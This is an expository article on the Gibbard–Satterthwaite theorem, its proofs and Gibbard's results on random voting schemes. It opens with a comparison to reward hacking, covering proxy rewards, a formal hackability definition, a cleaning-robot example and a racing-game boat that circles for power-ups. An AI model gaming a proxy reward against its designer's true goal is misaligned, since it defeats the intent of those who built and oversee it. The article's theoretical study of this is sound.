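# The Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem and the Rarity of Unhackable Proxy Rewards

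## What are a manipulable voting rule and a hackable reward?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that a voting rule with three or more possible outcomes either has a dictator or sometimes gives a voter reason to misreport their preferences. A similar result holds in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Designers often cannot write down the reward they want, so they train the agent on a stand-in. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that on any sufficiently rich set of behaviours, the stand-in will rank some pair of behaviours in the opposite order to the real reward, unless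 it is constant or ranks all the behaviours exactly as the real reward does.

### Voting rules and misreporting

An election has a set of voters and a set of outcomes, such as candidates for an office or possible sites for a school. Each voter ranks the outcomes from best to worst, without ties. A voting rule, also called a social choice function, takes every voter's reported ranking and returns one outcome. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, distinguishes this from a social welfare function, which returns a ranking for the whole group. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns voting rules that don't use randomness.

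The domain of a rule is the set of rankings that voters may hold. The domain is unrestricted if voters may hold any ranking. There are six possible rankings of three outcomes and 120 of five.

Under plurality, the most familiar voting rule, the outcome that the most voters rank first wins. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, show that plurality can be manipulated with only three voters and three outcomes, a, b and c. They break ties alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a.

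If voter 3 reports this ranking honestly, each outcome gets one vote, the tie goes to a, and voter 3 ends up with the worst of the three. If voter 3 puts b first instead, b wins with two votes. Plurality counts only the top of each ranking, so the only other option is to put a first, and then a wins again. No report makes c win, so voter 3 does best by falsely ranking b first.

Social choice theorists call this manipulation. Let f be the voting rule, P a voter's true ranking, and Q the reports of all the other voters. The voter can manipulate the rule if some false ranking P′ makes f(P′, Q) higher in P than f(P, Q). In the example, P is c, b, a, and Q consists of one vote for a and one for b. An honest report gives f(P, Q) = a, while a false ranking with b on top gives f(P′, Q) = b, which is higher than a in P.

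A rule is manipulable if this happens for at least one voter, one true ranking and one set of reports by the others. Otherwise it is strategy-proof. Under a strategy-proof rule, a voter does not need to guess how the others will vote, because honesty is at least as good as any lie whatever they report. Voter 3's gain, however, depends on knowing or suspecting how voters 1 and 2 will vote. If both had voted for a, voter 3 could not have changed the result.

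Some voting rules are strategy-proof. With only two outcomes and an odd number of voters, majority voting is one, since a vote for the outcome you like less can only help that outcome. Another is the rule that always picks whatever voter 1 ranks first. Voter 1 has no reason to lie, and lies by the others have no effect. Such a rule is dictatorial, meaning one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.

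Manipulation arguably does some good in the example, because the lie makes b win instead of a, and a majority (voters 2 and 3) prefers b. Conitzer and Walsh use "manipulation" as a technical term without moral weight, and they acknowledge that some writers see no reason for democrats to worry about it. They still find several harms. A popular outcome can lose merely because everybody expects it to lose, and the count then doesn't show how popular it was. Well-informed voters get more out of their votes than badly informed ones. Voters also waste effort working out how to vote.

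### Policies, returns and visit counts

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it is in one of finitely many states, such as the squares of a board, and takes one of finitely many actions. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1. The return of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards the agent earns by following it. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 three steps ahead adds 1 to the return.

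Rewards enter the return in a very simple way. Let F(s, a) be the visit count of a state and action under the policy: the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with the same discount on later visits. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. In mathematical terms the return is the inner product of the reward and the visit counts. The policy matters only through its visit counts, and the return is linear in them.

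A small environment from Skalse and colleagues illustrates the formula. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. Action 0 always leads to state 0, and action 1 always leads to state 1. The agent starts in each state with probability 1/2, and γ is 0.5. One policy switches state at every step. If the agent starts in state 0, it takes action 1 there at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a discounted count of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. It takes action 0 in state 1 at the steps between, for a discounted count of 1/2 + 1/8 + … = 2/3. Starting in state 1 swaps the two counts. Averaged over both starts, each of these state–action pairs has a visit count of 1, and the other two pairs have a count of 0.

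Let the reward be 3 for leaving state 0, 2 for leaving state 1, 1 for staying in state 1 and 0 for staying in state 0. The switching policy has a return of 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. The policy that always takes action 0 has a visit count of 1.5 for staying in state 0 and 0.5 for leaving state 1, so its return is 0 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. A different reward function would change these four reward values but not the visit counts.

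### True rewards, proxies and hacking

The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is what the designer optimises the agent for. Proxies are also common outside machine learning. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores as a measure of education and step counts as a measure of health. A proxy can work well for a while and then fail badly. Skalse and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

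Their formal definition compares policies two at a time. Write J₁ for the return under the true reward and J₂ for the return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

An agent that moved from π to π′ would gain proxy reward and lose true reward. If the policy set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on it.

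The easy cases of unhackability involve equivalent or trivial rewards. Two rewards are equivalent on a policy set if they rank every policy in it identically, as when the proxy is the true reward multiplied by two. They are unhackable because they never rank two policies in opposite orders. A reward is trivial on a policy set if it gives every policy there the same return. It is unhackable with any other reward because it never ranks one policy strictly above another, but it also gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy.

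The definition considers only how the true and proxy rewards order policies, not how far apart their returns are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the definition to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their surroundings, draws this contrast between ordinal and cardinal notions of safety. A proxy can misstate every return by a factor of a thousand and still be unhackable, while a tiny error can make a proxy hackable if it reverses a close comparison between two policies. If two policies tie under one reward but not the other, that does not count as a reversal.

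### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot in a house that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot chooses once which rooms to clean, so it has eight deterministic policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1), in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen. The owner might ask for only the attic, which gives the proxy (1, 0, 0), or for the attic and the bedroom, which gives (1, 1, 0). The returns of all eight policies are as follows.

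| Rooms cleaned | True reward (1, 1, 1) | Attic-only proxy (1, 0, 0) | Attic-and-bedroom proxy (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way. The proxy returns are 1 and 0, and the true returns are 1 and 2. The eight policies form 28 pairs, and this is the only pair that the two rewards rank in opposite directions, but one such pair is enough to make a proxy hackable.

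The attic-and-bedroom proxy is unhackable because switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return, though it may leave it unchanged. Policies with a proxy return of 0 have a true return of 0 or 1, those with a proxy return of 1 have a true return of 1 or 2, and those with a proxy return of 2 have a true return of 2 or 3.

This proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. It gives the same return for cleaning the attic alone as for cleaning the attic and the kitchen, though the owner would rather have both rooms clean. It also doesn't ensure the best result, because a robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom already has the highest possible proxy return and so has no incentive to clean the kitchen. Unhackability guarantees only that increasing the proxy return never lowers the true return.

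We can simplify a reward by leaving rooms out or by giving different rooms the same value. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy is (1, 1, 1). This pair is unhackable because, under both rewards, any two rooms are worth more than any one, and all three are worth more than any two. If the kitchen's true value were 3, the pair would be hackable, because the proxy would rank the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, by 2 to 1, while the true reward would rank the kitchen higher, by 3 to 2.5.

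Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that omissions do no harm as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the designer keeps. This rule is slightly too lenient. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.8 for the kitchen, and the proxy omits the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. Yet the attic and kitchen together have a true return of 1.8, against 1.5 for the bedroom, while the proxy gives them 1 and still gives the bedroom 1.5. The order reverses because the kitchen's 0.8 exceeds the gap of 0.5 between the attic and the bedroom. The omitted details have to be small compared with the smallest nonzero difference between proxy returns, which is hard to check in any world larger than this house.

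All of this also depends on the robot having only eight policies. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward, but no such proxy exists when the policy set contains an open set, in which any policy can change slightly in any direction and still be in the set.

### Why the two invite comparison

In both settings a designer writes a rule and somebody else optimises within it. Voter 3 takes plurality with its alphabetical tie-break as given and looks for the report that gives the best result. The robot takes the proxy as given and looks for the rooms with the highest return. The designer wants a guarantee that covers every case, so a single counterexample defeats it. With three voters and three outcomes there are 216 combinations of true rankings, and in each of them any of the three voters could switch to any of five false rankings. Under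 a strategy-proof rule, none of these 3,240 lies gets the voter a better result. Failing this strict test does not mean that trouble will follow. Voters may be honest in many elections under a manipulable rule, and Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, matches the terms of reward design with those of mechanism design, the part of economics that works out which rules will lead self-interested people to a desired result. A mechanism corresponds to a reward function together with the rules of the environment. Incentive compatibility, the property that people do best by being honest, corresponds to an agent gaining nothing from reward hacking. He concludes that everything economists know about the limits of mechanisms also applies to reward design.

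That is a strong conclusion to draw from a correspondence between terms, because the two settings differ in who holds private information. Voters know their own rankings, and the designer of the voting rule has to rely on what they report. The cleaning robot has no hidden ranking to report. It optimises the proxy that the owner gave it, and if anyone knows something that the proxy leaves out, it is the owner.

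## Why does a strategy-proof voting rule need a dictator?

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, trace discussion of strategic voting back to Pliny the Younger and the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull. Whether every voting rule is vulnerable to it is a much newer question. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, recounts that in 1960 the economist William Vickrey found two conditions that together make a rule immune to manipulation, and conjectured that every immune rule meets them. A year later, Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which insincere voting never helps a voter, but they could prove something similar only for a class of rules called majority games.

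Gibbard proved the theorem in 1973, and Satterthwaite found it independently in his doctoral thesis the same year. According to Eichinger (2009), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, Satterthwaite wrote his 1975 paper after reading Gibbard's proof.

Plurality, which uses only the top of each ballot, is easy to manipulate, but a rule that uses the whole ranking can be manipulated too. In an example from Gibbard, each ballot gives four points to the outcome in first place, then three, two and one. Voter 1 ranks the outcomes x, y, z, w, and voters 2 and 3 both rank them w, x, y, z. Honest ballots give x ten points and w nine, so x wins. If voter 3 reports w, y, z, x instead, x drops to eight points and w wins with nine.

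### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose a voting rule takes a ballot, meaning a reported ranking of the outcomes, from each of a finite number of voters, accepts every possible ranking, and picks a single outcome without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win, the rule is dictatorial or manipulable. Dictatorial rules are always strategy-proof, so under these conditions the strategy-proof rules are exactly the dictatorial ones. Each condition is necessary, because a rule that breaks it can be strategy-proof without a dictator.

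Majority voting between two outcomes is the standard example of why the theorem requires at least three. *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, a textbook chapter, considers the smallest case, with two voters and the outcomes a and b. There are four possible combinations of ballots and therefore sixteen possible rules, of which six are strategy-proof. Two of the six always return the same outcome, and two have a dictator. Under each of the remaining two, a fixed outcome wins unless both voters prefer the other, so both voters have some influence and neither is a dictator.

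The condition concerns only outcomes that can win, which may be fewer than the names on the ballot. If ten candidates stand but the rule just holds a majority vote between two of them, it is strategy-proof and has no dictator. This is why Conitzer and Walsh state the theorem with a third possibility, that the rule is "imposing", meaning that some outcome can never win. Adding a dummy candidate who can never win to an ordinary election also makes the rule imposing, but it does not make the rule strategy-proof if at least three other candidates can still win.

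Weber's *Alternatives vs. Outcomes* shows that adding dummy alternatives, which can never win, does not avoid the theorem. Suppose a voter could change the winner from x to y by switching between two rankings that differ only in where they place the dummies. Both rankings order x and y the same way, so the voter would gain by switching in one direction or the other. A strategy-proof rule must therefore ignore the dummies, and the theorem applies to the remaining outcomes. An imposing rule escapes the theorem only if fewer than three outcomes can win.

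A rule that may return several winners can also be strategy-proof without a dictator. One example returns every outcome that at least one voter ranks first. A voter's favourite is always among the winners, and naming something else can only remove the favourite and add a worse outcome. With several winners, though, the meaning of "strategy-proof" depends on how voters compare sets. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2020) presents a theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz that considers optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. If there are at least three outcomes, each can be the sole winner, and neither kind of voter ever gains by lying, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners. In the example above, this is true of every voter.

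Most elections must end with one winner, and as Conitzer and Walsh point out, the original theorem applies again under any fixed method of choosing one from the set. Suppose the alphabetically first member of the set wins, one voter ranks b first, and the only other voter ranks c first, a second and b last. If both vote honestly, the set is {b, c} and b wins. If the second voter instead puts a first, the set is {a, b} and a wins, which that voter prefers to b.

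Having a rule return a full ranking instead of a single winner does not help much either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers rules that treat all voters equally and place x above y whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategy-proof with five or more outcomes and an even number of voters, or with four outcomes and a number of voters divisible by four. The proof uses a computer search for two base cases and extends them by induction. The result is narrower than Gibbard and Satterthwaite's because it applies only to rules that treat voters equally, and a rule can give some voters more weight than others without having a dictator.

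The remaining conditions are that the rule does not use chance and that voters may hold any ranking. A rule that elects the favourite on a randomly drawn ballot gives nobody a reason to lie, and no one voter always decides. If the outcomes lie along a line, such as possible tax rates, and every voter likes an outcome less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, then choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof.

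### The reversal condition

Suppose one voter's ballot changes from P to P′ while the others stay the same, and the winner changes from x to y. Under a strategy-proof rule, P must rank x above y. Otherwise, a voter whose true ranking was P could get y instead of x by reporting P′. Likewise, P′ must rank y above x, or a voter whose true ranking was P′ would gain by reporting P. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, includes this reversal, from x above y to y above x, in the definition of strategy-proofness.

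A voting rule is strategy-proof exactly when the condition holds for every ballot change, because a successful lie is a ballot change that breaks the condition. In the plurality example from the previous section, voter 3's lie broke it by changing the winner from a to b when the honest ballot already ranked b above a.

It follows that a winner keeps winning if a voter changes their ballot without moving anything from below the winner to above it. This property is called monotonicity. It implies that a strategy-proof rule respects unanimity, meaning that if x can win at all and every voter ranks x first, then x wins. If some set of ballots elects x, we can replace them one at a time with any ballots that rank x first. No replacement moves anything above x, so x keeps winning. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) states that a rule is monotonic and unanimous if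 and only if it is strategy-proof and every outcome can win.

### Menus

We can also describe strategy-proof rules by the menus they give voters. A voter's menu, as *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) calls it, is the set of outcomes that voter could bring about by submitting different ballots while everyone else's stay fixed. Under a dictatorial rule, the dictator's menu contains every possible outcome, and everyone else's contains only one. In a yes-or-no majority vote, a voter's menu is {Yes, No} if the others are evenly split and has a single member if they aren't.

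Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a rule is strategy-proof if and only if every voter always gets the best outcome on their menu. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) uses this theorem to describe rules in a way that makes their strategy-proofness obvious. Each description shows that a person's report cannot change their menu and that an honest report gets them their favourite outcome from it. In the plurality example, voter 3's menu is {a, b}, but an honest report gets a, the worse of the two.

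Menus also help explain why sharing power between voters fails. Suppose two people must choose between a, b and c. Voter 1 strikes out the option they rank last, and voter 2 picks from the other two. Voter 2 has no reason to lie, but voter 1 sometimes does. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is a, b, c and voter 2's is b, a, c. If voter 1 is honest, they strike out c and voter 2 picks b. If voter 1 pretends to like b least, the menu is {a, c} and voter 2 picks a, which is voter 1's favourite. Voter 1 gains by striking out the option voter 2 would have picked, even though they like c less.

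### The proof for two voters

Let f be a strategy-proof rule for two voters with at least three possible outcomes. By Weber's argument, we can leave out candidates who can't win. Let M(P) be voter 2's menu when voter 1 submits the ballot P. Voter 2 always gets their favourite from M(P), so we only have to determine which menus are possible.

Let t be the outcome that P ranks first. Then t is on the menu, because if voter 2 also ranks t first, t wins by unanimity.

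The rest of voter 1's ranking does not affect the menu. Suppose that P and P′ both rank t first, and that some other outcome x is in M(P) but not in M(P′). Let voter 2 rank x first and t second. Then x wins if voter 1 submits P, and t wins if voter 1 submits P′. If P is voter 1's true ranking, they can get their favourite by submitting P′ instead, which contradicts strategy-proofness. The strike-out rule above fails because the rankings a, b, c and a, c, b have the same favourite but give voter 2 different menus, {a, b} and {a, c}.

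Next, the menu contains either t alone or every outcome. Suppose instead that it contains some x other than t but lacks some z. Since only voter 1's favourite affects the menu, we can let voter 1's true ranking put t first and z second. Let voter 2 rank z first and x second. As z is not on the menu, x wins. But if voter 1 falsely put z first, both ballots would have z on top and z would win. Voter 1 prefers z to x and would therefore gain by lying, which again contradicts strategy-proofness.

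We must still show that the size of the menu cannot change with voter 1's favourite. Suppose that putting s first leaves voter 2 only s, while putting t first leaves voter 2 every outcome. Choose a third outcome z. Let voter 1 truly rank t first, s second and z last, and let voter 2's favourite be z. If voter 1 is honest, voter 2 gets z, voter 1's worst outcome. By putting s first, voter 1 would get s instead, which again contradicts strategy-proofness.

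So there are only two possibilities. If the menu always contains just voter 1's favourite, voter 1 is a dictator. If it always contains every outcome, voter 2 always gets their favourite and is a dictator.

The last step would fail with two outcomes. Suppose a wins unless both voters prefer b. The menu is {a} if voter 1 votes for a, and {a, b} if voter 1 votes for b. The size of the menu depends on the ballot, but voter 1 can't exploit this. If voter 1 honestly votes for b, the worst result is that a wins, which would also have happened if voter 1 had voted for a.

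Shah uses the third outcome differently in a set of lecture slides. A voter can "secure" an outcome if it wins whenever that voter puts it first. Shah first shows that for any two different outcomes a and b, either voter 1 can secure a or voter 2 can secure b. Suppose voter 1 can secure a, and let c and d be any two other outcomes. Then either voter 1 can secure c or voter 2 can secure d. Voter 2 can't secure d, because if voter 1 put a first and voter 2 put d first, both outcomes would have to win. So voter 1 can secure c, and therefore every outcome.

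### More than two voters

The result extends to more voters by induction. Demuynck, following a 2001 proof by Arunava Sen, merges voters 1 and 2 into a single voter whose ballot counts for both. If three voters use the rule f, the merged rule is g(P, R) = f(P, P, R), where P is the merged voter's ballot and R is voter 3's.

The merged rule is also strategy-proof. Suppose the pair's true ranking is P and both report P′. They can switch from P to P′ one at a time. Each person's true ranking is P, so because the original rule is strategy-proof, neither switch leads to a winner that P ranks higher. The pair therefore gains nothing by misreporting. The merged rule has one voter fewer and the same possible outcomes, so by the two-voter result it has a dictator.

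If that dictator is voter 3, then voter 3 is also a dictator under f. Let a be voter 3's favourite, and suppose instead that b wins when voter 1 submits P and voter 2 submits Q. If both submitted P, or both submitted Q, a would win. Changing voter 2's ballot from Q to P therefore changes the winner from b to a, so by the reversal condition P must rank a above b. But changing voter 1's ballot from P to Q also changes the winner from b to a, so P must rank b above a, which is a contradiction.

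Now suppose the merged pair is the dictator. Fixing voter 3's ballot leaves a strategy-proof rule for voters 1 and 2 under which every outcome can win, so one of them is a dictator for that ballot. Suppose voter 1 is the dictator when voter 3 reports R, and voter 2 is the dictator when voter 3 reports R′. Since R and R′ differ, there are outcomes a and b such that R ranks a above b and R′ ranks b above a. If voter 1 ranks b first and voter 2 ranks a first, b wins under R and a wins under R′. A voter 3 whose true ranking is R would then gain by reporting R′, which contradicts strategy-proofness. So the same voter is the dictator whatever voter 3 reports.

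The same argument works for four or more voters, with the other ballots changed one at a time. Svensson and Reffgen (2014), in *The proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem revisited*, also start with two voters and use induction for the rest. The reduction can hold even when some rankings are not allowed. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (2025) shows that if the allowed rankings meet a mild richness condition and every unanimous and strategy-proof rule for two voters has a dictator, then so does every such rule for more voters.

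Gibbard's proof used Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns methods of combining individual rankings into one group ranking. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, such a method must have a dictator if it respects unanimous preferences and orders each pair of options only by how the voters order that pair. Vlek outlines how Gibbard turned a strategy-proof voting rule into such a method. To compare x and y, he moved both to the top of every ballot, kept each voter's order between them, and checked which one won. This method satisfies Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, who is also a dictator under the voting rule. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a computer-checked proof.

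### Ballots that are not rankings

Many elections use ballots other than rankings. Under approval voting, voters tick as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. Under other systems, voters score each candidate out of ten. The theorem as stated above doesn't apply directly to these systems, because a voter's ranking doesn't determine which ballot is the honest one. Somebody who prefers a to b and b to c could honestly tick a alone or both a and b.

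Gibbard avoided the problem by proving a more general theorem about game forms. In a game form, each player chooses a strategy from their own set, and the chosen strategies together determine an outcome. A strategy can be a ranking, a set of ticks, a list of scores, or a complete plan for several rounds of voting, and none is labelled as honest. A strategy is dominant for a player if it serves their preferences at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every ranking of the outcomes they might hold. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a player who can force any of those outcomes by choosing the right strategy.

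This follows from the theorem about rankings. We can turn any straightforward game form into a strategy-proof voting rule by asking each player for a ranking and playing a dominant strategy for it on their behalf. The voting rule has the same possible outcomes as the game form. To see this, suppose some combination of strategies produces x, and every player ranks x first. Replacing the strategies one by one with dominant ones leaves the result at x, because each player already has their favourite and a dominant strategy never gives them a worse result.

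So if there are at least three outcomes, the voting rule has a dictator. Suppose the dictator ranks x first, but the others could choose strategies that produce some other outcome y. Let all the others rank y first, and replace their strategies with dominant ones. The outcome must stay y, but under the voting rule the dictator gets x. This is a contradiction, so the dictator can force x in the original game form too.

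For approval voting, the theorem means that some voter with some ranking has no ballot that is best however the others vote. Suppose a voter prefers a to b and b to c, and ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate. If the other ballots give a no ticks, b three and c four, ticking only a lets c win, while ticking a and b makes b win on the tie-break. If the other ballots give a three ticks, b four and c none, ticking only a makes a win on the tie-break, while ticking both makes b win with five. The voter therefore does best by ticking b in the first election but not in the second. Scoring candidates out of ten has the same problem, since a high score for b helps b beat c but also helps it beat a.

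Gibbard's general theorem implies that, without a dictator, a voter's best ballot will sometimes depend on what the other voters do. It does not imply that voters must lie, since neither of these approval ballots misstates the voter's order of preference.

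## Does choosing by lottery rescue voting?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules that pick a winner without chance, but many elections use some chance, for instance to break ties. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied what he called decision schemes, which turn the voters' rankings into a lottery that gives each outcome a probability of winning. He worked out what every strategy-proof decision scheme looks like.

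### Honesty when the result is a lottery

A voter's ranking of outcomes does not determine how they compare lotteries. Somebody who ranks c first, b second and a third might prefer a certain b to a coin toss between c and a, or might prefer the coin toss. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the voter prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. A utility function fits a ranking if higher-ranked outcomes have higher numbers.

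A scheme is strategy-proof if an honest ranking gives a voter at least as much expected utility as any false one, whatever the others report and for every utility function that fits the voter's true ranking. Plurality with random tie-breaking fails this test. Suppose again that voters 1, 2 and 3 put a, b and c first, respectively, and that voter 3 ranks them c, b, a. Let voter 3's utilities be 1 for c, u for b and 0 for a, where 0 < u < 1. An honest ballot leads to a three-way tie, with an expected utility of (1 + u)/3. If voter 3 puts b first instead, b wins for certain and voter 3 gets u, which is more than the honest ballot gives if u is above 1/2. Voter 3 does better by being honest if u is below 1/2, but the scheme is still manipulable because honesty has to be at least as good as lying for every u.

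We can also test a scheme without mentioning utilities. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) explains that one lottery is at least as good as another under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking exactly when, for each outcome x, it is at least as likely to produce x or something better. Voter 3's honest ballot gives a 1/3 chance of c and a 2/3 chance of c or b. The lie changes these chances to 0 and 1. Neither lottery has the higher chance in both cases, so which is better depends on u.

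### Gibbard's three schemes

Gibbard gives three examples of strategy-proof schemes. In the simplest, we draw one ballot from a hat and its top outcome wins. A voter's ballot matters only if we draw it, and then the voter wants their true favourite at the top. In the example, each outcome has a 1/3 chance if everyone is honest, and by lying, voter 3 could only move c's chance to an outcome they like less.

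Alternatively, we can collect the ballots, draw two outcomes at random and hold a majority vote between them, counting each ballot for the outcome it ranks higher. Because the ballots don't affect the draw, a false ballot can change the result only by reversing the voter's order of the two outcomes drawn, which can only replace the one they prefer with the other. Suppose that voter 1 ranks the outcomes a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks a last. In majority votes b beats both a and c, and c beats a, so b wins with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. If voter 3 falsely ranked a above b but still below c, a would beat b, and voter 3's worst outcome would win with probability 1/3 instead of 0.

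In the remaining example, we toss a coin to decide whether to draw a ballot or a pair. Honesty is best in either case and the ballots don't affect the coin, so honesty is also best on average. By the same argument, choosing among strategy-proof schemes with fixed probabilities is strategy-proof.

Gibbard calls all three schemes unattractive. His theorem also rules out a better alternative, in which a scheme picks out the strongest outcomes in a sensible way and uses chance only to choose among them.

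### One voter or two outcomes

Gibbard calls a scheme unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the lottery, and duple if only two fixed outcomes can win. He proved that every strategy-proof scheme is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. Drawing a ballot is a mixture of dictatorships, one for each voter, which are unilateral, while drawing a pair is a mixture of majority votes, one for each pair of outcomes, which are duple. A unilateral scheme need not be a dictatorship. It could give voter 1's first choice a probability of 1/2, their second choice 1/3 and their third choice 1/6.

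Some mixtures of this kind are not strategy-proof. For example, a unilateral scheme that always picks voter 1's last choice gives voter 1 a reason to lie. The exact version of the theorem therefore adds two conditions. When a voter swaps two neighbouring outcomes on their ballot, the probability of every other outcome must stay the same, and the outcome that moves up must not become less likely to win. A scheme is strategy-proof if and only if it meets both conditions.

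The conditions are sufficient because we can turn a voter's true ranking into any false one by swapping neighbours, with each swap raising an outcome above one the voter truly prefers. Each swap can then only move probability from a better outcome to a worse one. The other probabilities must stay fixed because otherwise some voters would gain by lying. If reordering a voter's top three outcomes changed the total chance that one of the three wins, a voter who valued those three almost equally, and everything else at almost nothing, would report whichever order gave the higher chance.

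The proof that only mixtures remain is based on how much probability moves between x and y when a voter swaps them. Under a strategy-proof scheme, this amount is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on how each voter ranks x against y and one that depends only on the swapping voter's ballot. Parts of the first kind add up to duple schemes, and parts of the second kind add up to unilateral schemes.

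The theorem also gives a new proof of the result for rules without chance. Such a rule always gives one outcome a probability of 1, and a mixture can do this only if all its components always agree. The rule must then be unilateral or duple, so it has a dictator or at most two possible outcomes.

### Avoiding outcomes that everyone would reject

Voting on a randomly drawn pair can elect an outcome that every voter ranks below another. If all voters rank the outcomes a, b, c in that order, we draw b and c a third of the time, and b wins although everybody prefers a. A scheme avoids this if it is ex post Pareto optimal, meaning that an outcome has no chance of winning when all voters prefer some other outcome to it. Gibbard shows, in a corollary he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, that with three or more outcomes the only strategy-proof schemes that meet this condition are random dictatorships,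 in which each voter has a fixed probability of being the person whose favourite wins.

The proof needs only the case in which all voters share a favourite, z. A duple scheme for two other outcomes would make one of them win, so the mixture cannot contain it. Every pair leaves out some outcome that could be z, so the mixture contains no duple schemes. In a unilateral scheme controlled by voter k, who ranks x first, x would have to win for certain if the others also ranked it first. Their ballots don't affect this scheme, so x wins for certain whatever they report, and voter k is a dictator within it. Unanimity, the requirement that a shared favourite always wins, is therefore enough to leave only dictatorial schemes in the mixture. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends this conclusion to lotteries over sets of outcomes.

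A stricter condition, ex ante Pareto optimality, compares whole lotteries and requires that no other lottery would be better for everyone. Most random dictatorships fail it. Suppose two voters each have a 1/2 chance of deciding. Voter 1 values x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0, while voter 2 values z at 1, y at 0.9 and x at 0. The lottery between x and z is worth 0.5 to each voter, but choosing y for certain is worth 0.9 to each. Unequal chances don't solve the problem. If voter 1 decides with probability 0.8, the lottery is worth 0.8 to voter 1 and 0.2 to voter 2, and both would prefer y if they valued it at 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. Gibbard concludes that, with at least three outcomes, only a scheme with a single dictator is both strategy-proof and ex ante Pareto optimal.

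### Voters who are indifferent

The theorem about mixtures assumes that nobody ranks two outcomes equally, and Gibbard shows that it fails without this assumption. In a serial dictatorship, the dictator always gets a favourite outcome. If several outcomes tie as the dictator's favourite, a "prime henchman" chooses among them, and a fixed list breaks any remaining tie. Neither the dictator nor the henchman can gain by lying.

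This scheme is not a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. A duple component would give some pair of outcomes a positive chance on every set of ballots, but a pair has no chance when the dictator's only favourite is outside it. A unilateral component controlled by anyone else would sometimes overrule the dictator. The scheme would therefore have to be unilateral and controlled by the dictator, but then the henchman could never affect the result.

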